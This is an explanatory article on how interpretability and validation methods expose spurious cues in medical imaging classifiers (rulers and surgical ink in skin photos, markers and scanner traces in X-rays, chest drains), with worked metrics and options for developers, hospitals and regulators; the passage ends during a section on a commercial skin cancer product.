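# What happens after interpretability finds a spurious cue in a deployed model

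## What a spurious cue is and what can be done about one

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the answer in a machine learning model's training data but is not a sign of the thing predicted, so it misleads when conditions change. Relying on such cues instead of the intended evidence is called shortcut learning. The standard example is the ruler that dermatologists often lay beside a skin lesion to record its size when they suspect cancer. A model trained on their photographs can end up treating the ruler as a warning sign. Interpretability methods, which are used to find out what a model's output depends on, have exposed many such cues in medicine.

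The ruler story concerns a classifier that a Stanford University group published in *Nature* in 2017. The group took a general image-recognition network and trained it further on 127,463 pictures of skin lesions, according to *What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020). The group then compared the network with dermatologists, who decided from a picture whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The network matched 21 board-certified dermatologists, according to Stanford News (2017). Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist in the group, later told The Daily Beast that the dermatologists behind the images had mostly used rulers on lesions that worried them, and that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture had a ruler in it.

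This was a research model, a proof of concept on old images, and the group had not yet prepared it to diagnose new patients. Novoa did not say how large the effect was or how the group noticed it. Retellings have added what Novoa left out. One, quoted in Weird Universe's *AI and the ruler*, says the ruler was the single most influential thing in the picture. Novoa's claim was weaker, and *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) repeats it without strengthening it.

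### How a ruler becomes evidence

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training images, 100 of them malignant. A ruler appears in 60 of the malignant images and 90 of the 900 benign ones. The chance of malignancy is therefore 40% for images with a ruler (60 of 150) and just under 5% for images without one (40 of 850), compared with 10% overall. Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the labels, so the model can learn to rely on a ruler just as it can learn to rely on a ragged border.

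If the model is moved to a clinic where staff photograph every lesion with a ruler, the ruler no longer helps identify malignant lesions. If 10% of all lesions there are malignant, so are 10% of those photographed with a ruler. The model still raises its scores. In a clinic that doesn't use rulers, it lowers the score of every lesion, including melanomas.

Real datasets are less lopsided than this, but a network can learn a spurious cue from a smaller imbalance. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a rough count in which some kind of measuring tool appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, and the networks in that study learned to use it. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) went further by removing the information about the lesion itself and training a network on what remained. The network still scored above the level that dermatologists had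 reached on a separate melanoma benchmark. The researchers attributed this to artefacts of image acquisition, though some of the remaining evidence may have been legitimate, since the skin around a lesion can also carry diagnostic information.

### Three kinds of fault

Some spurious cues are marks in the image, such as rulers, surgical ink and the markers that hospitals place on chest X-rays. These marks come from the way someone took the picture and occupy particular pixels, so a developer can in principle crop them out, cover them or add them to other pictures as a test.

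A cue is harder to remove when it reflects what clinicians already suspect. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a network that raises its estimate of heart enlargement on X-rays labelled "PORTABLE". The estimate is often right, because technicians use portable machines for patients too sick to leave their beds. Kelly and colleagues cite a hip fracture model that relied in part on whether the scan was marked "urgent". Such a cue can also appear in a patient's records, such as an antibiotic order in the input to a model meant to detect infection. Researchers call this label leakage, because the information exists only if someone already suspects the diagnosis.

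External validation (testing a model on data from sites not used in training) can miss this fault entirely. Clinicians everywhere order portable scans for very sick patients, so the cue keeps working at other hospitals. But it gives doctors no information beyond what they knew when they ordered the scan. The model fails on patients whose illness nobody suspects yet, and they would benefit most from an early warning.

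The ruler also partly belongs here. It is a mark in the image, and it predicts cancer because a worried dermatologist put it there. Cropping removes the ruler but not the other effects of the same worry, such as a closer or sharper photograph.

When the target is badly chosen, the inputs may be sound, and the error lies in what the developer asked the model to predict. A model trained on biopsy decisions will learn which lesions doctors biopsy, and Du‐Harpur and colleagues point out that a decision to biopsy reflects risk, not a diagnosis of malignancy. Likewise, a score that predicts patients' future medical bills will rank them by spending when the hospital wants to rank them by illness. The model predicts its assigned target well, so its accuracy on that target is high, and the fault shows only when someone compares the scores with the outcome that matters. There is no cue to delete, so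 the developer has to choose a new target and retrain the model.

### The measures

Take the crudest model possible for the 1,000 images above, a rule that flags a lesion whenever there is a ruler in the photograph.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. The rule flags 60 of 100 malignant lesions: 60%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Here that is 810 of 900 benign lesions, or 90%.
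- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true: 60 of 150, or 40%.
- AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, with ties counting half. A malignant image has a ruler and a benign one has none in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs, and 42% of pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A rule that ignores the skin thus reaches 0.75. In the clinic that photographs everything with a ruler, it flags every patient. Specificity drops to zero, positive predictive value to 10% and AUROC to 0.5, but sensitivity rises to 100%, so anyone tracking only missed cancers would see an improvement.

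Most models produce a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but also sends more people with harmless moles for a biopsy. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing models but can hide some failures. Suppose a model judges the lesion but also adds a fixed amount to the score when the photograph contains a ruler. If every photograph contains one, all the scores rise together. The ranking and the AUROC are the same as they would be without rulers, but false alarms at the clinic's fixed threshold may multiply. Kelly and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

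Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. Melanoma makes up 2–5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess in practice and 30–50% of most test sets, according to the review *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On 1,000 lesions of which 400 are melanomas, it gives 360 true alarms and 120 false ones, a positive predictive value of 75%. If only 30 of the 1,000 are melanomas, it gives 27 true alarms and 194 false ones, and the value falls to 12%. A cue that lowers specificity by a few points therefore does far more damage in a clinic than a balanced test set would suggest. Developers often haven't tested their models on outside data. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical images had performed external validation.

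### Finding out what a model relies on

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a method that divides an X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid, calculates a probability of disease for each region, and takes the logarithm of that probability divided by the disease's rate in the population. If 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, a region that on its own would suggest a 2.4% probability gets a value of about 0.7, and one that would suggest 0.6% gets about -0.7. On one X-ray from a patient with pneumonia, the map gave negative values to the suspicious part of the lung and its highest values to the lower edges of the frame. The model's estimate was high for that dataset, and so in a sense correct, but for reasons that had little to do with the lung.

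Heat maps are more useful for raising the suspicion that a model relies on a spurious cue than for establishing whether it does. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing skin conditions, reports that the system's heat maps kept highlighting a ruler in the corner of the image because the mapping method responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges, so the highlighting may be partly a product of the method. Another problem is that people cannot see some cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) objects that people mostly inspect heat maps one image at a time and assume the cue is visible, although networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan and clinicians generally cannot. The paper's method averages the importance of each region over a whole dataset and compares the result with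 the same average for a model trained to predict sex.

Some models can be understood without a map because their arithmetic is readable. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Fitted to the invented images with the ruler as its only input, it would give the ruler a coefficient of 2.6, which means that the presence of a ruler multiplies the odds of malignancy by 13.5. A reviewer who knows dermatology would question that coefficient immediately. But coefficients are only readable when the inputs have names, and the inputs to a network that works from raw pixels don't. Coefficients can also mislead when two inputs are correlated, because the fitting procedure may split the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

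The most direct way to show that a model relies on a cue is a paired test, which runs the model on the same case with and without the cue and attributes any change in output to the cue. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) used a Heidelberg University set of 130 lesions, 23 malignant and 107 benign, with one plain and one marked picture of each. To test rulers, they pasted digital ones onto the plain pictures. An earlier study had checked that these were not significantly different from rulers on real skin, since a clumsy edit could itself change the output. A paired test also requires somebody to have thought of the cue. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington have tried to widen the search by training a generative model to produce versions of a lesion image that a given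 classifier would rate as more benign or more malignant, so that people could see what had changed.

Researchers can also look inside the network for internal features, which are patterns of activity they associate with a concept. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matched the components of a melanoma network with a list of concepts that included rulers, plasters and skin markings, and then calculated how much each mattered for the output "melanoma". This calculation is essential because a network can contain information that plays no part in the decision under study. Achara and colleagues cite work showing that clinical models often encode a patient's age or sex without this always leading to unfair predictions.

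### Who can act, and how

The developer can change the model and its instructions for use, the official manual that states the product's permitted and prohibited uses. The hospital or public agency that uses the model decides whether to run it, on whom and at what threshold. It also usually holds the records needed for a look-back, a review of past decisions to find and help the people affected. If a regulator has jurisdiction, it decides whether the product may stay on the market and for what purpose. Outside medicine, a court or a data protection authority may fill that role. Some tools that hospitals build for themselves have little or no outside supervision.

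For a skin cancer product that overrates lesions beside a ruler, the options come to this:

| | Developer | Hospital or agency | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps supplying the same version | Keeps using it | Leaves the authorisation as it is |
| Warn | Adds the ruler problem to the instructions for use | Tells staff to photograph without rulers | Publishes a safety notice |
| Restrict | Makes the software reject images with rulers | Confines the score to a second opinion | Narrows the authorised use |
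| Withdraw | Stops supply and recalls the product | Switches it off | Requests or orders a recall |
| Repair | Retrains the model and tests the new version | Checks the new version on its own patients | Reviews the evidence for the change |

Doing nothing can be defensible if a paired test shows that the cue has a trivial effect, or if the clinic uses rulers the same way as the clinics that supplied the training data. A warning takes the developer little effort but moves the work to the user. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei thought that changing every dermatologist's habits was highly unrealistic and might harm the dermatologists' own performance. They also had doubts about cleaning up the images, because cropping takes an experienced dermatologist's time and automatically removing the surrounding skin can introduce errors. They preferred to retrain the model so that the cue loses its influence.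 Withdrawing the model ends the harm immediately but also ends whatever good the model was doing, so whether withdrawal is worthwhile depends on what the clinic would use instead.

A hospital does not have to wait for the developer to find a fault. Kelly and colleagues propose that each healthcare provider keep its own test set, a representative sample of local patients that developers never train on. In the ruler clinic, such a set would show the excess of false alarms even if nobody there could name the cause. None of the five options, including repair, helps the patient who had an unnecessary biopsy last year or the one whom the model wrongly reassured, so reaching them takes a look-back at past cases.

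### Research models and deployed models

When a spurious cue is found in a research model, there is nobody to warn and there are no past decisions to correct. When the Stanford group noticed the rulers, the sensible response was to publish the problem and build the next dataset differently. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), a group of dermatologists and engineers that included Novoa, later wrote in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that the clinical impact of such tools would depend on their accuracy and generalisability across a range of diagnostic scenarios. Nobody was at fault for the lack of a recall, but the case also offers no evidence that warnings or recalls work. When a model is deployed on real people's cases, an investigator can check whether the manual changed, whether the hospital switched the score off, and whether anybody telephoned the patients.

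Deployed models are harder to examine. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei wanted to remove a bias that other researchers had measured in a proprietary model. They didn't have that model or its training data, so they skewed a public dataset until their own model showed a similar bias, then repaired that model. Success on a substitute model is good evidence that a technique can work, but it doesn't show whether the original model ever changed.

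Routine upgrades make the record harder still to interpret, since a company may replace an old network simply because a better one exists. In a comparison covered in HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts*, a first-generation network diagnosed 56.7% of skin cases correctly, a modern model 72.2% and expert dermatologists 74.2%. A clinic that switched to the modern model would get much more accurate diagnoses from its software, but it would need a new paired test to learn whether the reliance on rulers was gone.

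## Confirming that the model uses the cue and measuring the harm

Suppose the heat maps for a chest X-ray model keep highlighting one corner of the image, where technicians place a metal letter to mark the patient's left or right side. The model may be using the letter, or the highlighting may be an artifact of the mapping method. If the model uses the letter, the effect on patients could range from trivial to serious. An investigator can work through these questions in five steps.

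1. Suspicion. Somebody names a possible cue, prompted by a heat map, a list of the model's errors or knowledge of how the hospital works.
2. Paired test. The investigator adds or removes the cue and records how the output changes.
3. Matched comparison. If nobody can edit the cue out, the investigator compares patients with and without the disease who are alike in respect of the cue.
4. External validation. The investigator runs the model on data from other hospitals.
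5. Estimate of harm. The investigator works out how many missed cases and false alarms the cue causes at the place where staff use the model.

### Swapping markers between COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained research models like those in six of these publications and examined what they relied on. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific articles and from various websites. The 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore perfectly separated the positive images from the negative ones.

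Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image, which led the group to suspect that the models used these cues. The group then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. Markers more common in positive images raised the models' predicted odds of COVID-19, and those more common in negative images lowered them. To rule out an effect of the editing itself, the group also swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the output significantly less. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models also used a difference in how the two sources positioned their patients.

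A paired test can yield a single number. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, start from images that lack the cue and that the model does not put in the class associated with it. They add the cue and count how many images switch:

spurious score = P(model picks the class with the cue added | model does not pick it without the cue)

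If a hospital tag moves 180 of 200 hand X-rays into the class "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as reliant on the cue above 0.85 and as normal below 0.1. Those cut-offs suit an experiment in which the researchers plant the cue. In a hospital, a cue that pushed 5% of healthy patients over the alarm threshold would count as normal but could still cause many false alarms.

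Editing is not the only way to obtain a pair, as the Heidelberg photographs of plain and marked lesions show.

### Matching patients in a hip fracture study

A scanner leaves traces throughout an image, so nobody can crop them out. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, changed the mix of patients instead. They had 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, 3% of them with a fracture. From the image alone, their models could identify the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00, whether the order was marked "priority" with an AUROC of 0.79, and the fracture with an AUROC of 0.78. The models therefore detected these circumstances of the scan at least as well as they detected the fracture.

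The test set contained 207 images with a fracture. The group kept all of them and picked an equal number without a fracture, first at random and then by matching the patients on more and more characteristics. The AUROCs below are from the published paper, and the other figures are from an earlier version that Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) posted under the same title.

| How the group chose the images without a fracture | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
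|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Also similar in scanner and other care variables | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

Sensitivity hardly changes because the fractures are the same in every row. The decline in performance comes entirely from false alarms. When the patients without a fracture had similar histories and scans to those with one, the model flagged 128 of the 204 without a fracture (63%), compared with 74% of those with one. The 95% confidence interval for the last AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, which includes 0.50, the value expected from guessing.

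Badgeley and colleagues applied the same matching procedure to a hip fracture detector from the University of Adelaide, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was milder, but it shows that a model that relies on the bone can still perform well after matching. This helps to answer the objection that matching simply makes the task harder because an elderly patient who has just fallen may have other damage that looks like a fracture. The Adelaide developers had first trained a network to crop the image to the hip joint, and they kept the crop at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The New York group had shrunk whole X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels and retrained only the last layer of a network built for everyday photographs, using 572 fractures. They designed their model for research, to compare many variants quickly, and it probably relied on circumstances more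 than a carefully built product would.

A doctor who knows the patient's circumstances and then consults such a model may count the same evidence twice. In the study, the care variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve on that. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the image score with the patient and care variables as if they were independent. The AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that learned from all the inputs together, a small but statistically significant loss.

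Matching is also useful when the suspected cue is a patient's sex or race. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that take images and text, samples the same grid of findings and labels for every demographic group. Without this matching, a gap between two groups might only mean that they had different illnesses.

### Testing pneumonia models at another hospital

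In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the images from Indiana University's network. Because the rates differed so much, a rule that ranked images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test set.

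In the two collections together, 91.5% of the pneumonia images are from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the images without pneumonia are from the NIH. For a random pair with one image of each kind, the rule ranks them correctly when the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which happens in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs. In another 25.2%, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule ties them, and a tie counts as half. The total is 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857, close to the value on the test set.

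A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the test images all came from one hospital, it scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as within either training hospital, and comparisons between the two hospitals had inflated the 0.931. Pooling the data may have helped, since networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. However, the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so all three Indiana scores are imprecise.

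To test whether differences in prevalence were the cause, the group built five training sets of 20,000 patients. Half of each set came from each hospital, and the overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored at those two hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the natural comparison, in which the hospitals differed in many other ways.

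Removing the metal side marker would not have solved the problem. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, and on average 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable scans made on the wards, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, from those made in the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one type stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

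DeGrave and colleagues found a sharper drop in their COVID-19 models, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when the group counted only Spanish images on which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The group then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer spurious cues because both the positive and the negative images came from the same region. Those models also did well on images from the source they were trained on but badly on images from elsewhere.

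The performance a model keeps at a new hospital may still be partly spurious. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well in new data as in the original data, and that differences in patients' positioning also appeared in both. Such cues, like the "PORTABLE" label, can keep working at other hospitals. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19 itself.

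### What followed for models and datasets

The networks in the pneumonia study were research models for a simulated screening task. DeGrave and colleagues built their networks to imitate published ones but did not say whether any hospital had adopted the originals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging. The paper gives shortcut learning as a major reason. This shortage of viable models makes wide use on patients unlikely but does not rule it out.

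Some later work focused on checking the data before anyone trains a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that surveys a large collection of X-rays and selects some for people to review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue. If a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains the cue that network detects. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish data, and models trained on that data still learned something that failed elsewhere. A dataset can evidently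 pass a check for sharpness and contrast and still contain other cues, or acquire them when a developer combines it with negative images from another source.

Older datasets remain in use despite their faults. The NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset took its labels from radiologists' reports, and some of its positive images show patients after treatment. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* addresses this by repeating its main experiment on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

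DeGrave and colleagues asked researchers to routinely report details about patients, hospitals and image processing. Badgeley and colleagues pointed out that the largest public X-ray datasets lacked scanner details and care variables, so nobody could use those datasets for a matched comparison like theirs. It is unclear whether these studies changed any formal reporting standard.

### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

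In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. X-rays taken afterward show both the drain and the collapse. Zech and colleagues warned that a network trained on such images might learn to detect the drain, and might then miss a pneumothorax in patients who arrive in an emergency department without one.

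Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that this had happened with a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known research model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The group then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain, and found that 80% did. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The group uses the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a category contains unlabelled subgroups and good results on the largest conceal poor results on the others.

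A simple sum shows how the concealment works. Take 100 collapsed lungs, 80 with a drain and 20 without, and suppose that a model's sensitivity is 95% for the first group and 60% for the second. It finds 76 of the 80 and 12 of the 20:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

The model misses 8 of the 20 untreated patients, who are the ones who need the tool. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are being treated. A hospital that read only "sensitivity 88%" in a brochure would think the model quite good. The developer could raise that figure without improving the model, because sensitivity would be 93% if 95% of the test cases had drains.

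A model can also perform worse on some subgroups for reasons other than a spurious cue. The Adelaide hip fracture detector, whose performance did not drop after matching, detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones.

Other researchers have found the same weakness with drains. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet did poorly on collapsed lungs of every size when there was no drain, and did better as the share of cases with drains rose. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested systems closer to commercial products. They ran prototypes from the medical equipment manufacturer Siemens Healthineers on 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. The AUROC for one-sided collapses was 0.767 with a drain and 0.601 without in an intermediate version, and 0.892 and 0.831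 in the final version. The developers had trained the final version on fewer images, but all the positive ones included an outline of the collapsed lung's edge, which gave the network the location of the collapse. They had also added images from more clinics, including a few from the Munich hospital, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

Published figures for products on the market often don't show how well they detect a collapsed lung in patients without drains. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) reports a test of nine tools authorised for sale in Europe on 394 X-rays. Sensitivity ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, but the report does not separate patients with drains from those without. According to Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses*, Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax found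 94% of simple collapses in a test at four American hospitals. A high overall sensitivity limits how low the sensitivity can be for patients without drains. If 80% of those patients had had drains and the product had found every one of them, it would still have needed to find 70% of the rest to reach 94%. To reach an overall sensitivity of 88%, it would have needed to find only 40% of the rest. A hospital should therefore ask for the share of test patients with drains, and preferably for separate results.

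### Estimating the harm at the site of use

A hospital cannot tell from a fall in AUROC how many people the fault affects. Zech and colleagues also set an alarm threshold, chosen on each test set so that the network would detect at least 95% of pneumonias. On the Indiana images, the network detected 38 of the 39 cases but raised about 2,900 false alarms among 3,768 patients without pneumonia, or 76 for every true alarm. On the combined images from the two training hospitals, it raised fewer than three for every true alarm. Pneumonia was much rarer in Indiana, which explains part of the difference, but specificity also fell, from 71% to 23%.

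Estimating the harm from missed cases requires the number of patients who lack the cue, the model's sensitivity for them, and what happens to a patient whom the model misses. An emergency department that sees 50 untreated collapsed lungs a year and buys the model from the calculation above would expect 6 misses based on the brochure. At 60% sensitivity, the model would miss 20, or 14 more than expected.

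The harm from those 14 misses depends on how the department uses the model, so an investigator can't judge it from error rates alone. In the Munich hospital, X-rays waited about an hour and a half on average for a radiologist's report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. If the model only moves urgent images up the queue, a missed patient waits about as long as before, or slightly longer because others have moved ahead. If staff send patients home when the model finds nothing, a missed patient may die.

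The count should also leave out patients whose illness the staff had already recognised, which is the purpose of timing tests on sepsis alerts.

Local figures can show that a tool has a problem without explaining it. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compares two vendors' tools at one referral hospital, with CT scans as the reference. For collapsed lungs, 38% of one tool's alarms were true. Only 4% of the other's were, or 24 false alarms for every true one. A spurious cue could be the cause, but so could a low alarm threshold or the rarity of the condition. The hospital has good reason to act on the 4% in any case, but finding out whether a cue is responsible would require a paired or matched test.

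### Cues that nobody suspects

All of these tests except external validation start from a specific suspected cue. Heat maps appear to offer a way to find one, and Adebayo and colleagues measured how well they do it. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they trained some models to rely on a planted cue (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) and others to ignore it. They then scored how closely each heat map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the cue. Their rule of thumb was that a score of 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate resemblance and anything above 0.75 is a strong one.

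For the tag on hand X-rays, four mapping methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on models that relied on it, so the maps did point to the cue when it was in the image. But on models that ignored the tag, they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. With the dog photographs, the simplest method scored higher on the model that did not rely on the cue (0.76) than on the one that did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background. When the images did not contain the tag or the stripe, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model, and a developer who does not know what to look for is in this situation.

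The group also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had not been warned about possible cues gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 if they saw any kind of explanation and 4 if they saw none. The explanations made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only one explanation method lowered the median to 2. That method measures how much the output depends on a concept the user supplies, so it works only for someone who already suspects a particular cue.

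Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They first criticised the measure of resemblance, showing that in a toy example with simple shapes it gave a heat map of pure noise a score of 0.965, where a perfect one scored 1. As an alternative, they trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models it had not seen. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time from heat maps, depending on the cue, and 80% to 89% from lists of the most influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on images without the cue.

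This is a fair correction to the claim that the methods fail, but it is of limited help to a hospital. The classifier was trained on dozens of models that the researchers knew had a particular fault, while a hospital has only one model and doesn't know what its fault is.

Newer methods automate some of the visual inspection. The 2025 method by Achara and colleagues, which averages heat maps over a whole dataset, uses three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict a patient's sex, and one trained for the original task on data in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated. It ranks the regions of the image by their importance to each model, then correlates the first two rankings after removing what the third can explain from both. A high correlation means that the audited model relies on the same regions as the sex model for reasons the task does not explain. On faces, chest X-rays and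 brain scans, the results were stable across repeated training runs and reflected how strongly sex and label were correlated in the training data.

An average can hide a cue that appears in only some of the images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the calculation to each image and sort the resulting maps into groups. They tested five datasets, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions, and found that a single dataset could contain several distinct patterns with different error rates. An auditor who used the groups to decide which images to inspect first could find a large proportion of a model's errors in a subset of the images. Both methods partly overcome Adebayo and colleagues' objection. The auditor no longer needs to know what the cue looks like, but must still name an attribute,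 such as sex, and have it on record for the patients.

Another approach is to look for groups of patients on whom the model does badly, without using heat maps. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple algorithm to group X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features, without giving it information about drains. In the group with few errors, 84% of the patients had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same algorithm did not separate the subgroups that the radiologist had identified. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) applies similar methods to two chest X-ray datasets and again identifies drains as a cue. The model's confidence that a lung had collapsed was higher when there was a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

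*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a weakness in sorting images by a network's internal features. Training encourages the network to discard variations that do not matter for the task, such as small differences in how a machine records an image. These variations may therefore be hard to find in the features even when they affect the network's accuracy. Hospital records rarely note them either, so the paper analyses the frequency content of the images instead.

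A generative model can also help find possible spurious cues. DeGrave and colleagues trained one to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the borders of the image. Someone still had to recognise that the marker and border changes were medically irrelevant, and the group swapped the markers by hand to check that its diagnostic models used them.

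## Warning users instead of changing the model: a skin cancer product

Moleanalyzer pro was already on sale when dermatologists found that it responded to ink. The German company FotoFinder Systems sells the software in the European Union as an approved medical device. A doctor photographs a mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens held against the skin, and a neural network gives the picture a score between 0 and 1, with scores above 0.5 counted as malignant. *Skin lesions of face and scalp* (Haenssle, Winkler and colleagues, 2021) describes the network as a modified version of Inception_v4, a general image-recognition network from Google, trained on dermatoscope pictures.

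Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen, for instance to show where to cut. Doctors at Heidelberg University became suspicious before anyone had made a heat map, because they noticed that unchanged moles were getting malignant scores when ink was visible in the picture.

### The ink experiment

In *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) ran a paired test on 130 Heidelberg lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), which Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei later reused. Besides the plain and marked pictures, they made a third set by cropping out the ink by hand.

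| Pictures of the same 130 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

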